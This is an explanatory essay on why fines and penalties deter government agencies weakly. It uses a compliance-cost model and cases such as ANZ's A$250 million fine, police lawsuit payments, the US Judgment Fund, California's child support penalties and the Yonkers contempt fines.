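# Why fines and penalties deter government agencies weakly

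## How a fine is meant to change behaviour

A fine is money that a court or regulator orders an offender to pay for breaking a rule, and it normally goes to the state. Governments fine companies for polluting rivers, misleading customers or losing personal data, and in many countries they can fine public bodies for the same things. A public body is any organisation that a government runs, such as a ministry, an agency, a city utility, a public hospital or a state-owned laboratory.

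Scholars of regulation have doubted for decades that fines work as well on public bodies as on firms. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared the two under the same American air-pollution and drinking-water laws and found that public bodies broke the rules more often and received severe penalties less often. The same doubt applies to state AI labs, which develop the most capable AI models under government ownership or direct control. Understanding how a fine works on a firm makes the reasons for this doubt easier to follow.

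### Becker's arithmetic

Deterrence means preventing a breach by making the expected penalty larger than the gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in a 1968 paper. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the paper's reprint, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. Offenders, on this view, have the same motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. Someone who would get an income Y from an offence, and who faces a chance p of a punishment worth f in money, can expect

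p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts income into satisfaction. Raise p or f and the total falls, so fewer people offend.

An organisation's gain from breaking a rule is often the money it saves by not complying. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, gives the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If a fine is certain, the firm pollutes only when hauling costs more than the fine. The price of hauling is the firm's compliance cost, meaning the cost of obeying the rule. Fines are rarely certain, so the firm compares its compliance cost with the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. It obeys when the compliance cost is lower.

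In an invented case, a safety measure costs a firm 10 million, and going without it carries a 30% chance of a 50 million fine. Going without the measure saves 10 million but costs an average of 15 million in fines, so the firm installs it.

A 15% chance of a 100 million fine would give the same expected fine of 15 million. Becker saw that using larger fines less often saves the state money, since inspectors and courts are expensive and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies enormous fines imposed very rarely. But offenders who like risk respond more to the odds than to the amount, and Becker thought the crime data of his day pointed to offenders of that kind. Judges and juries may also be reluctant to convict when the fine is so large. And nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, as Polinsky and Shavell note. A regulator that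 seldom penalises anyone can therefore only partly make up for it with larger fines.

### From the fine to the manager

In Becker's model, the offender who decides whether to break the rule also pays the fine. In a company, managers decide whether to install a safety measure, but the fine comes out of shareholders' money. For the fine to change the managers' behaviour, the shareholders' loss has to affect them in some way. The Australian bank ANZ is a recent and unusually well-documented case.

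In December 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered ANZ to pay A$250 million. The bank had mishandled a A$14 billion government bond sale, failed to reply to hundreds of customers in financial hardship, failed to pay tens of thousands of customers the interest it had promised, and kept fees it had charged to dead customers, according to *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025), a statement from ASIC, the country's corporate regulator.

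ANZ's profit fell first, dropping 10% to A$5.89 billion for the year, according to *Ex-ANZ execs lose bonus millions after record fine* (Rose, 2025). The bank had admitted the breaches in September and had joined the regulator in proposing a penalty of A$240 million. The fine explains only part of the fall in profit, since redundancies cost the bank A$414 million in the same year.

The board then cut executive pay. Citing an Australian prudential standard that requires banks to link executive pay to risk outcomes, ANZ announced that no Australian-based group executive, except those in acting roles, would get a short-term bonus. It also said that some of the long-term awards due to the former chief executive, Shayne Elliott, would drop to zero. Rose put the lost bonuses at A$32 million, including A$13.5 million for Elliott. Elliott sued but dropped the case in July 2026, according to LawFuel's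 *Former ANZ CEO Abandons Court Fight Over Unpaid Bonus* (2026).

Reuters' *ANZ hit with second “strike” as shareholders dissent over pay report* (2025) reports that 32.36% of votes at ANZ's annual meeting went against the pay report, above the 25% needed to defeat it. It is hard to tell how much of that was anger about the fine. Because this was the second defeat in a row, shareholders also had to vote on removing the board, and 97.73% voted against removal, according to The Nightly's *ANZ receives second strike against remuneration report* (2025).

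ANZ came nowhere near bankruptcy, the last step. A regulator can keep fining a persistent offender until it goes bankrupt, or take away its licence. In the conventional theory, as Konisky and Teodoro describe it, a new entrant that is willing and able to obey then takes over the market.

Even in a firm, a fine loses much of its deterrent effect. ANZ's shareholders received the same dividend as the year before, despite the fine. The regulator's statement lists seven earlier penalties since 2017, totalling A$75.9 million, and several of the newer breaches continued through those years. The judge said penalties were "not to be regarded as a cost of doing business", which suggests that the bank may have regarded them that way.

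Across larger numbers of firms, managers do seem to suffer. Boards were 21.8% more likely to dismiss a chief executive in the year after a penalty from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Toxic CEOs*, the University of Georgia's account of research on cases from 2002 to 2020. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had identified as responsible for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006, and found that 93% lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period. Another team, whose results CPA Practice Advisor reported, found that firms had fired only 39% of the perpetrators in 237 cases, and that 64% of those fired went on to new jobs. Differences in the samples probably account for much of the gap. Karpoff and colleagues counted everyone who had left by the time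 the authorities finished, whereas the other team counted dismissals when the misconduct came to light, and included private lawsuits and corrected accounts.

### Losses on top of the fine

A fine is also news, and customers and investors may act on it. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 penalties on listed companies in Britain between 2001 and January 2011. Regulators there normally announced nothing until a case was over, so the market's whole reaction could be measured around a single announcement. Over three days the companies' shares fell 1.68% further than market movements would explain. The researchers subtracted the fines and any compensation from the loss in market value and attributed the remainder, nearly nine times the size of the fines, to lost reputation.

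The average combines two different results. Shares fell when the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, but there was no measurable fall when the victims were outsiders, as in lapses over money laundering. Larger payments did not go with larger losses of reputation. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) used a much broader sample, 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct at American listed companies, and found average falls of only 0.08% to 0.12%, with larger ones for severe incidents in influential media. A firm can therefore lose far more than the fine if it cheats the people it trades with, but may lose little beyond the fine if it harms strangers. Many public bodies may lose little beyond the fine whoever they harm, because they have no shares and their customers cannot go elsewhere.

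### Compensation, and the effect on others

A fine differs from compensation, which goes to the people the breach harmed. ANZ refunded A$3.8 million across some 18,900 accounts over fees and delays that followed customers' deaths, and the court then imposed a A$35 million penalty for the same failings. Becker described fines as compensating "victims", but he meant the rest of society, whose treasury receives the money. People who know who injured them can often sue. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state needs its own enforcers mainly where victims cannot easily find out who harmed them, which is true of much pollution and many data leaks. When a public body pays, compensation leaves the government, but a fine may not.

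The judge in the ANZ case wanted "both specific deterrence and general deterrence". Specific deterrence discourages the offender from doing it again, while general deterrence discourages everyone else. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed its own policy in *Post-implementation review* (2024), which cites research on environmental fines. In that research, penalties for some firms improved compliance at others because the regulator had gained a reputation for acting. A fine could thus fail to change the hospital that pays it and still make other hospitals more careful, though they could also conclude from it that the consequences are minor.

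### Where public bodies get their money

The effect of a fine on a public body depends on how that body is funded. A ministry has no profit to lose. The legislature sets its budget, usually every year, and funds it from taxes and borrowing. An agency, a separate organisation with a narrower job such as issuing driving licences, may get its money from its parent ministry, from fees, or from both. A city utility bills people for water or power much as a private one would, but elected councillors commonly approve its rates. Public hospitals receive a fixed budget from a health ministry, or payments from a public insurer for each treatment.

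State-owned laboratories depend on research budgets and on contracts with other parts of government. Some are contractor-run, meaning that an organisation outside the government, often a university or a company, manages the laboratory for a fee and so has money at stake.

Few public bodies face competitors, and closing one is seldom a believable threat. Konisky and Teodoro observe that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business for breaking environmental rules. They also argue that complying is a greater burden for public bodies. A private firm whose rivals face the same rule can raise its prices to cover the cost. A public manager has to win political support for a higher water rate or a bigger budget, which adds to the burden of buying equipment such as pipes and filters.

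### The rule for any organisation

Becker's comparison needs two more terms before it fits both firms and public bodies. An organisation complies if

C < p × F × r × w

C is the compliance cost, p the chance of a penalty, F the size of the fine, and r the share of the fine that the organisation itself loses after any refund or extra funding. The last term, w, is how heavily the decision-maker weighs a loss to the budget.

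For the invented firm, r and w are both 1, because it gets none of the fine back and its managers count the company's loss in full. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 50 million × 1 × 1, or 15 million, which is more than the cost of 10 million. In real companies w is lower than 1, as ANZ's record suggests, which weakens the deterrent. The calculation also leaves out lost customers and share value, which strengthen it.

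Because the terms multiply, small shortfalls compound. If p, r or w falls by a fifth, the right-hand side drops to 12 million, which is still enough to make the safety measure worthwhile. If any two of them fall by a fifth, it drops to 9.6 million, which is not enough.

The case that fines deter public bodies weakly rests on three premises, one for each of these terms:

1. Public bodies bear a smaller share of their fines, because the money stays within government and a treasury or parent ministry may make up the loss. This lowers r.
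2. Their managers weigh the loss less, because they answer to politicians and voters and have no owners looking for profit. This lowers w.
3. Regulators punish public bodies less often than they punish firms. This lowers p.

The premises are independent, so one can fail for a particular body while the others hold. A utility that gets no refund and must pay the fine from its customers' bills may have an r close to 1 and a low w. If C is also higher for public bodies, as Konisky and Teodoro argue, the terms on the right need not fall as far for the fine to fail to deter.

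A weak deterrent can still change some decisions. Suppose r and w are both one half for a public body in the invented case. Its managers then feel an expected penalty of 3.75 million, which is enough to get a 2 million safety measure built but not a 10 million one. There is some sign of this in Britain, where the ICO cut back its fines on public bodies from 2022 to 2024. Several data protection officers, who oversee how an organisation handles personal data, told the ICO that the smaller threat had made it harder to argue for resources.

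## Where the money goes when a public body is fined

Many fines on public bodies only move money from one public budget to another, which skeptics often cite as a reason to doubt that such fines work. These fines could still deter, because the body that broke the rule may end up poorer. How much poorer depends on the route the money takes.

### Three routes

If a regulator fines a ministry 50 million, the ministry pays from the budget the legislature gave it. The money normally goes to the national treasury, which funded that budget, so the government as a whole neither gains nor loses. The ministry has 50 million less for staff and services unless the treasury returns the money, which it could do at no net cost because it has just received the same sum.

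If a national regulator fines a city 50 million, the money passes from one government to another, and from the city's taxpayers to the country's. The city council can make up the loss to the department that broke the rule, but it has to cut other services, raise taxes or borrow to do so. Inkster, a Michigan town of 25,000, raised property taxes by an average of $178 per household to cover a $1.37 million settlement over a police officer's conduct. That money went to the victim, but residents would have paid for a fine in the same way.

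A city utility can pass a fine on to its customers. One with 500,000 customers could cover a fine of 50 million by charging each of them an extra 100. The customers cannot switch suppliers, and some may be the people the breach harmed, which is one source of the complaint that fines punish victims twice. The council that approves the rates decides how much of the fine the utility itself bears. If it refuses an increase, the utility has to take the whole amount from its maintenance or staff budget.

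### Why a transfer can still deter

Every fine is a transfer, including a fine on a firm. ANZ's A$250 million fine moved money from the bank's shareholders to the Australian state and left Australia as a whole no poorer. Economists count this as an advantage of fines over prison, which uses up money and working lives. The fine could still deter ANZ because the bank itself lost the money. So the fact that a ministry's fine stays within government cannot by itself explain why it would fail to deter the ministry.

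A fine's effect on a public body depends on whether a treasury or parent government makes up the lost money. When a company's headquarters covers a subsidiary's fine, it loses money and so has a reason to discipline the subsidiary's managers. A city council that covers a department's fine is in the same position. But a treasury that receives a ministry's fine and then refunds the ministry has lost nothing, so it has much less reason to discipline the ministry's managers.

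Refunds of fines can also be hard to detect. The legal scholar Peter Schuck warned in a 1983 book that legislators sympathetic to a programme might quietly restore the money to its budget. If a ministry pays a fine in March and gets a slightly larger budget in the autumn, the increase may be an unlabelled refund.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the wider problem in the late 1970s while studying state-owned firms under socialism. Firms that lost money rarely closed, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers who expected this had little reason to control costs. Kornai called the expectation that someone else will cover an organisation's losses a soft budget constraint. An organisation with a hard budget constraint has to bear its own losses.

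The expectation matters more than any single rescue. Managers decide whether to install a safety measure before they know whether a fine will come, so the r in the compliance rule is the share of the fine that they expect to lose. In the invented case from the previous section, the measure costs 10 million and going without it carries a 30% chance of a 50 million fine. If the managers expect the treasury to make up four-fifths of any fine, r is 0.2 and the right-hand side becomes

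0.3 × 50 million × 0.2 × 1 = 3 million

The expected loss has fallen from 15 million to 3 million, so the managers save money by leaving the measure out. The fine would work only if r were above two-thirds. The regulator could instead raise the fine to more than 167 million, but a larger fine does more damage to public services, which gives the treasury a stronger reason to refund it.

The same treasury may also pay for compliance, which encourages agencies to obey the rule. If it covers four-fifths of a safety measure that costs 10 million, the managers compare the remaining 2 million with an expected loss of 3 million, and they install it. A soft budget constraint therefore weakens a fine only when the treasury pays fines more readily than it pays for compliance. This is probably common, because a fine comes with a deadline and a threat to services, while a request for new equipment competes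 with every other request in the annual budget.

### Who pays when people sue the police

Lawsuits against American police departments have produced unusually detailed evidence on refunding. The payments compensate plaintiffs, so the government does not get the money back, but the department that caused the loss can still be shielded from it. UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz found that individual officers paid 0.02% of the more than $735 million that plaintiffs won over six years. In *How Governments Pay* (2016), she then investigated where the rest came from.

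She sent public records requests to the jurisdictions of the 70 largest American law enforcement agencies and of 70 smaller ones, and followed up with calls and emails for almost two years. She got answers on 62 of the large agencies and 38 of the smaller ones, which together employ over 26% of the country's officers.

| How the jurisdiction pays | 62 large agencies | 38 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
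| From central funds, with nothing from the agency | 26 | 11 |
| From the agency's own budget | 12 | 1 |
| From a central fund that the agency pays into | 17 | 5 |
| By a mixture of methods | 7 | 3 |
| Through insurance, with nothing from the agency | 0 | 12 |
| Through insurance, with the agency paying towards the premium | 0 | 6 |

Scholars had mostly assumed that cities paid from general funds and that departments would be more careful if they had to pay from their own budgets. About half of the agencies in the study did contribute something. But many of those lost nothing, because the city gave them the money first, as Jack Preis noted in his review of the study for Jotwell.

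Chicago is the clearest case of other city services bearing the cost of police lawsuits. From 2012 to 2014, the police department's budget included an average of about $16.5 million a year for lawsuits, which it could not spend on anything else. Lawsuits cost over $52 million a year, and the city paid the difference. A police spokesman told Schwartz that the department did not have to cut back on overtime or equipment. But a former city attorney recalled that when police liability rose, the city had less money to test poor children for lead poisoning.

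Lawsuits against Boston's police department cost about three times the $1.3 million a year allocated for them, and the city covered the excess. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the police department pays into a central fund, but the city gives it the money to do so "dollar for dollar". At the Broward Sheriff's Office in Florida, the allocation was usually enough, but the claims manager was confident that the office could "go to the county and ask for more!" if it ran out. Kornai called this expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint.

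Schwartz estimated that lawsuits had no financial effect on at least 60% of the large agencies and at least 13 of the 17 smaller agencies whose jurisdictions had no outside insurer. For these agencies, r in the compliance rule was close to zero, even where the accounts recorded them as paying.

Thirteen agencies without outside insurance reported a real loss. The Illinois State Police received $50,000 a year for lawsuits, spent about $3 million, and made up the gap with money meant for cars and computers. The Minnesota State Patrol put off hiring and equipment purchases. Some of these agencies could still turn to the state for larger sums. Illinois asked the legislature for extra money to pay a $40 million settlement over a wrongful conviction, and in Texas the state's general fund takes over once a claim passes $250,000. In Kansas City, by contrast, the state reimburses the first $1 million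 a year and the police department pays the rest.

Since 2000, Washington, D.C. has required its agencies to pay settlements of less than $10,000 from their own budgets in cases less than two years old. The city chose not to raise those budgets to compensate, explaining that doing so would remove the incentive to control settlement costs.

It is less clear that paying makes departments behave better. Schwartz asked officials at five agencies that pay from their own budgets. Two, from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department and the California Highway Patrol, thought paying made management more careful. The other three, from Minnesota, Illinois and Ohio, said they would manage risk just as carefully if they didn't pay. Officials have an obvious interest in giving either answer. The Los Angeles department also had serious misconduct scandals while it was paying, and the Justice Department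 investigated it.

The amounts may be too small to deter agencies. Lawsuits took 0.09% of the California Highway Patrol's budget and 1.44% of the Los Angeles department's. Schwartz could not compare misconduct across agencies, because they record complaints and uses of force differently or not at all. She therefore has strong evidence about who loses the money but little about how they respond.

### Insurers and small departments

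Small towns differ because many buy insurance or join a risk pool, a shared fund into which many local governments pay premiums. Twenty-one jurisdictions in the study did so, and in fourteen of them the police department paid none of the premium. A lawsuit therefore put none of those fourteen departments' money at risk, although in practice some small departments could lose everything.

An insurance pool that covers almost every local government in Idaho set eight conditions for the jails it insures, including a policy on strip searches and at least two officers on duty at all times. A county that failed to comply would have its coverage cut from $3 million to $1 million. All but eight of the 44 counties made the changes. Those eight were mostly small and remote, with old buildings or too few staff.

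Insurers can also raise a town's premium beyond what it can pay, or refuse to insure it. Lincoln Heights, Ohio, disbanded its sixteen-member police force after its insurer raised the premium to more than a tenth of the department's $800,000 budget and demanded a $100,000 reserve for each future incident. Maywood, California, lost its insurance in 2010 and closed its sixty-person department. The county sheriff took over policing in both towns. Managers of risk pools told Schwartz that they rarely price a town out or drop its coverage.

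The insurer's threat to a small department is believable because a neighbouring force can take over the work. New York could not close its police department and hire another, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could not shut down the Navy. An insurer also has no voters to please, whereas a mayor who cuts a police budget over a lawsuit may lose votes at the next election. A small department may therefore be under more pressure than a large one that pays millions, even if it pays nothing itself.

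### Making federal agencies repay

By default, the US federal government pays court awards against its agencies from the Judgment Fund, a permanent fund that Congress set up in 1956 and later extended to settlements. Agencies generally do not pay the money back, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026). The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury office that runs the fund, lists only two exceptions in *Reimbursing the Judgment Fund*: disputes with contractors, and employee claims of discrimination or whistleblower retaliation.

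The No FEAR Act, formally the U.S. Congress' *Notification and Federal Employee Antidiscrimination and Retaliation Act of 2002* (2002), made the employee claims an exception. An agency has to repay the fund from its operating money, which Congress said "should improve agency accountability". But Congress also asked agencies not to lay off staff to find the money, and suggested spreading large repayments over several years to protect their missions.

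The Act raised r from roughly zero to roughly one for a single kind of payment, which makes it a useful test. GAO's *The Judgment Fund* (2008), a review by Congress's auditors, covered the first three years. The fund paid $45.1 million in 625 cases at 36 agencies, and by March 2007 the agencies had repaid 99% of it. The average time to repay fell from 7.5 months in the first year to 2.9 months in the third.

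Officials at the agencies GAO visited said the requirement had no substantial effect on their budgets, operations or willingness to settle. Several agencies had changed their training to stress their greater financial liability. The Interior Department reported that some money meant for its work had gone to repayments, and the Federal Aviation Administration created accounting codes to track what discrimination cases cost it.

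Although refunding was no longer an obstacle, the payments were probably too small to do much more than that. The median was $27,250, and the total of $45.1 million over three years comes to about $420,000 a year for each agency. GAO's review did not measure whether discrimination fell, because the Act told it to study the effects on agencies' operations, budgets, staff relations and settlements.

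The repayment rule partly failed in contract disputes, which involved far more money. The fund paid about $1 billion in 475 cases from 2002 to 2006, and agencies had repaid only half of it by March 2007. In 179 cases they had repaid nothing. An agency without enough money can legally ask Congress for more. GAO found that several had done so, and that the White House budget office or Congress had sometimes turned them down. The Treasury had no power to collect the debts, so they stayed unpaid and the central fund kept bearing the loss.

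### California's late computer system

California's child support penalties are the clearest example of money that did leave the fined government. Federal law required every state to run a certified computer system for tracking child support, originally by October 1995. Only one state met the deadline (Roberts and Turetsky, 1998, *New Federal Child Support Legislation on Computer Penalties, Incentive Payments, Medical Support*). Congress gave the others two more years, but 24 states were still uncertified in July 1998.

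California began paying penalties to the federal government in 1998 because it did not have a single statewide system. The penalties totaled nearly $1.2 billion by 2007, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Analysis of the 2007-08 Budget Bill*. Once a first version was working in September 2006, the state applied for certification, which put further penalties on hold. It received certification in December 2008.

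Under the compliance rule, the penalties should have worked well, because the state as a whole lost the money and the penalties kept coming. Compliance also cost the state little, because the federal government, which imposed the penalties, paid most of the bill for the computers. The federal share was 80% for many systems in the late 1990s and 66% for some later ones, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a summary of the statute. California still took about ten years from the first penalty to certification.

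Part of the explanation is that the state could not comply simply by spending money. County district attorneys had been running the programme locally, and the system working in 2006 combined two older ones. Ohio had similar trouble. It received a $43.4 million penalty in 2001, and Route Fifty's *Feds fine Ohio $43.4m over child welfare system woes* (2001) reported that Ohio also had to spend $7.4 million on repairs to keep its system going. A fine does much less to change an organisation that is trying and failing to comply than one that could comply but would rather not.

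The penalties may still have pushed California to act. *Child Support Enforcement* (2000), another report by the Legislative Analyst, describes how in 1999, a year after the penalties began, the legislature took the programme away from the district attorneys, created a new state department to oversee it, and changed who was responsible at state level for building the system. But development money for it did not arrive until the 2003–04 budget year, according to the California Department of Child Support Services' *Annual CCSAS Summary Report* (2024). No similar state escaped the penalties, so it is hard to say how much later the system would have come without them.

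California's state and county governments disagreed about who should bear the loss. The Daily Journal's *Davis Says Counties Should Pay $100M in Child Support Penalties* (1999) reported that Governor Gray Davis proposed in January 1999 that counties pay $100 million of the penalties. Under state law, reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Welf & Inst Code Section 10088*, the state could replace some or all of the money that a county's child support agency lost to the penalties if the agency met the deadlines in its work plan and cooperated in building the statewide system. Such a refund need not weaken deterrence, because the agency gets its money back only if it does what the penalty was meant to make it do.

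California has moved towards making counties pay the whole penalty when they are late in reassessing people who receive care at home and the state loses federal money as a result. According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 118, a 2025 bill, the state and the counties would split the penalty in the 2025–26 budget year, and the counties would pay all of it from July 2026.

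## What a fine means to a public manager

California paid its child support penalties itself and still took about ten years to comply. A public body can pay an entire fine itself without changing its behavior if its decision-makers care little about the loss. In the compliance rule, w is the weight they give that loss.

In the invented case, the managers' expected loss fell to 3 million once they counted on the treasury to make up four-fifths of any fine. If they also count each million lost to a fine as only half a million, w is 0.5 and the expected loss becomes

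0.3 × 50 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5 million

The regulator would now need a fine of more than 333 million to get the 10 million safety measure built. Even with no refund, the right-hand side would be only 7.5 million, so a low w alone can make this fine too small. The value of 0.5 for w is only an illustration. The reasons to expect w to be below 1 come mostly from legal scholars' arguments about what officials want, and from a few cases.

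### Votes and dollars

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made an influential version of the argument in 2000. He was writing about compensation for people whose land a government has taken or whose constitutional rights it has violated. Many scholars justified this compensation in the same way as damages against firms. They reasoned that a factory's owners will take account of the harm it does to its neighbours if they have to pay for it, and could otherwise ignore it.

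Levinson objected that this reasoning depends on the owners' wish for profit, so it fails when a government takes the factory's place. Officials do not keep what the treasury saves or pay what it loses. They respond to votes. A payment therefore influences them only if it loses them support, votes, allies or career prospects. Whether that happens depends on who ends up paying, whether those people notice, and how much influence they have.

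Theorists of government disagree about when a fine deters a public agency. Suppose that a city of 100,000 households saves 8 million by not treating its sewage properly and is then fined 5 million. On the simplest theory, officials do what most voters want, and voters are roughly like a firm's shareholders. Each household gains 80 from the breach and loses 50 to the fine, so most voters are happy for the city to continue. If the fine were 10 million, most would want it to stop.

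Other theorists think that small, organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Few households will campaign over a loss of 100 each, but a developer who saves several million because the city never makes him pay for a treatment plant will campaign and donate. Officials who depend on the developer may ignore even the 10 million fine. Still others think officials mainly protect their own departments, so they mind a fine that comes out of money they control and hardly notice one that comes out of somebody else's.

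Levinson concluded that trying to deter governments by making them pay would probably have disappointing, and perhaps perverse, results. Compensation can backfire because it may buy off opponents. Homeowners in the path of a new road are few, angry and easy to organise, so taking their land is politically difficult. Generous payments may quieten them and shift the cost to taxpayers who barely notice it, making the next road easier to build. Fines avoid this problem because the victims do not receive them.

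He also found an asymmetry in the usual case for making governments pay. Its supporters assume that a city will ignore the harm a road does to homeowners unless it has to compensate them, but that it will count the time drivers save even though they pay it nothing. If officials count benefits that bring in no revenue, they may well also count harms the city doesn't pay for. If they consider only the budget, then charging the city for harms without paying it for benefits would give them a reason to build too few roads.

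The premise about fines has a similar problem. If a manager cares little about the budget because it is not his money, he should also care little about spending it on the safety measure. Halving both sides of the compliance rule doesn't change his decision. With no refund, he would compare 5 million with 7.5 million and install the measure, just as a firm would. So indifference to money cannot by itself explain why a fine would fail; he has to care less about a dollar lost to a fine than about a dollar spent on obeying. This is plausible, because obeying takes money now from projects he has chosen, while the fine may never come, or may come after he has left.

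### Why a payment may still hurt officials

Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), accepted that governments respond mainly to political incentives but reached a different conclusion from Levinson. Elected officials spend public money in the ways they think will serve them best politically. A court judgment takes some of that money away, so they have to drop a project, raise taxes or borrow, each of which hurts them politically. Rosenthal therefore expected officials to spend money on preventing losses so that they could keep control of the rest of the budget.

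His main evidence is that legislatures keep passing laws to protect governments from lawsuits, which they would have little reason to do if payments did politicians no harm. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for ordinary injuries, rules out punitive damages, the kind of award most like a fine. In a case that the Supreme Court decided in 1901, Congress went further: while the appeals were under way, it forbade payment of judgments that the plaintiffs had already won.

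This is good evidence that legislators care about the money. It is weaker evidence about the managers who decide whether to fix a pipe or retrain an officer, since a legislature can care a great deal about a payment that doesn't affect the responsible agency, as was often the case for the police departments in Schwartz's study. The laws also suggest that politicians who mind paying may address the payment without addressing the harm.

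Rosenthal thought the case for making governments pay was weak for ordinary accidents, because voters already give officials reasons to prevent them. He thought it was stronger for violations of constitutional rights, which voters may tolerate or even want. By the same reasoning, a fine adds the most pressure when voters would not punish the breach themselves, and adds little for a water utility whose customers are already furious.

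Serkin (2006), in *Big Differences for Small Governments*, argued that Levinson's criticism is strong for national governments but much weaker for towns and suburbs. Homeowners dominate politics in small places, and they want high house prices and low property taxes. Because those taxes fund the town, voters bear the cost when it has to pay compensation, as they did in Inkster after the police settlement.

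Small governments may even react too strongly. Serkin thought the prospect of a $500,000 judgment could stop a town from passing a regulation that would do more good than harm. He therefore proposed lowering what local governments pay. In the compliance rule, w could be above 1 for a small town. Large cities are a harder case because they rely less on property taxes and face more pressure from interest groups. Serkin cites the economist William Fischel's rough dividing line of 100,000 residents between small and large governments.

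Serkin was writing about payments to landowners, so his argument applies only partly to fines. A town that avoids compensation by leaving land alone gives up a policy it was free to pursue, while a town that avoids fines obeys the law. But both kinds of payment affect voters in the same way, and the effect is much less direct for a national ministry, whose fines go unnoticed in a budget that millions of taxpayers share.

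### What company managers fear

Homeowners are the closest thing a town has to shareholders, but they are a weak substitute. Shareholders can sell at any moment and see a falling share price the same day, while a resident who dislikes how the city handles sewage has to sell a house and move. Most taxpayers of a national government cannot leave at all, and they vote on the whole government at once, so a fine on one agency competes for their attention with taxes, schools and every other campaign issue.

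A badly run company also risks a takeover. If fines and scandals push down its share price, a buyer may acquire it cheaply, replace the managers and profit from running it better. Nobody can buy a public hospital or a ministry this way. A higher government can sometimes step in, but it does so for political reasons and usually after a crisis, while a bidder can act as soon as it sees a chance to profit.

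Bankruptcy also works differently for a city than for a company. When a company cannot pay its debts, a court can sell its assets, and its managers can lose their jobs and often their reputations. An American city can file for bankruptcy if its state allows it, but its creditors cannot force it to, and the court cannot sell city hall to pay them. The city continues to exist and collect taxes. The usual consequence for its politicians is a loss of control, because states often appoint a board to supervise spending.

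Permanent closure is the hardest threat to believe. A regulator that closed the only hospital in a region would harm the patients it was trying to protect, and the government would still have to treat them somewhere. A national tax office, unlike the small police forces of Lincoln Heights and Maywood, has no neighbour that could take over its work. A threat to stop one activity until the public body corrects a fault is much more believable.

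### Several goals and a short time in office

A company's managers can compare almost any two uses of money by asking which earns more, but the director of a public hospital has no such common measure. She has to shorten waiting lists, keep patients safe, train doctors, protect medical records and stay within budget, and her minister may care about only one of these in any given year. A fine for losing medical records gives her some more reason to protect them, but if newspapers are reporting how many people are waiting for operations, she will probably still spend the next million on operations.

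Having several goals can also raise w. A director who went into medicine to treat patients may care more than a bank executive about losing a million, because she knows how many operations it would have paid for. Rosenthal's argument applies to her at least as well as to a mayor, but less well to managers whose own projects are safe from cuts.

Limited time in office lowers w more reliably. Suppose a mayor would have to pay for a safety measure this year, but the fine for going without it would arrive in about six years. If she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of still being mayor then, and does not care what happens to her successor, her w is about one-third. A successor who has to pay the fine can truthfully blame her for it.

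Company executives also move on, but they can lose money over a penalty even if they leave before the firm pays it. The share price falls when investors learn of a likely penalty, which may be years before payment. Boards can also hold back part of an executive's pay and cancel it later, as ANZ's did with its former chief executive. Most public managers have no shares and little deferred pay to lose.

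### Getting the money to obey

Getting money to comply with the law takes a public manager far more political effort than getting money to pay a fine. To fix a leaking treatment plant, a utility manager has to ask councillors for higher water rates, perhaps just before an election, and explain why the plant is failing under his management. If he waits and the regulator fines the utility, councillors who would have refused a request for new pipes will grudgingly approve money for the fine because the law requires it.

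A fine can also help a manager who wants to comply. He can tell the council that a regulator is forcing the issue, which may persuade it to pay for the pipes. British data protection officers described this effect to the ICO. The fine can make compliance politically easier even if losing the money would barely affect the managers, but only if the manager is willing to ask the council.

According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, the US Energy Department may use its nuclear defence money to pay environmental fines at nuclear weapons sites only if the President did not ask Congress for money to comply, or if Congress provided the money and the Energy Secretary did not use it. The rule protects the department when the President asks and Congress refuses, which is fair to managers, who cannot buy equipment without funds. But it also lets Congress refuse to fund compliance without losing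 any of its weapons budget to the resulting fine.

### Yonkers, 1988

In Yonkers, New York, a federal court tried to set a fine large enough to overcome all of this. Judge Leonard Sand found in 1985 that the city had deliberately segregated its housing and schools by race for decades. He ordered it to provide 200 units of public housing in its mostly white neighbourhoods and to plan for more subsidised homes there. The city council stalled. In January 1988 it agreed to a settlement that required it to pass a housing ordinance within 90 days, but then refused to do so.

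Obeying would have cost the city little money, while defying the court could have cost it a lot. Justice William Brennan wrote in *Spallone v. United States* (1990) that the council offered to give back about $30 million in federal housing grants if the Supreme Court eventually freed it from its duty to encourage the later housing. The drawback of obeying was political. Residents shouted "Traitor!" at council members who voted to comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yonkers Defies U.S. Judge on Housing Order*.

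Sand ordered the city to act by 1 August or pay $100 for the first day, with the fine doubling every day after that. Each council member who voted against the ordinance would pay $500 a day, and would go to jail if the defiance lasted until 10 August. The council refused by four votes to three, and the fines began on 2 August.

| Day | Fine for that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
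| 7 | $6,400 | $12,700 |
| 14 | $819,200 | $1.6 million |
| 21 | $104.9 million | $209.7 million |
| 22 | $209.7 million | $419.4 million |

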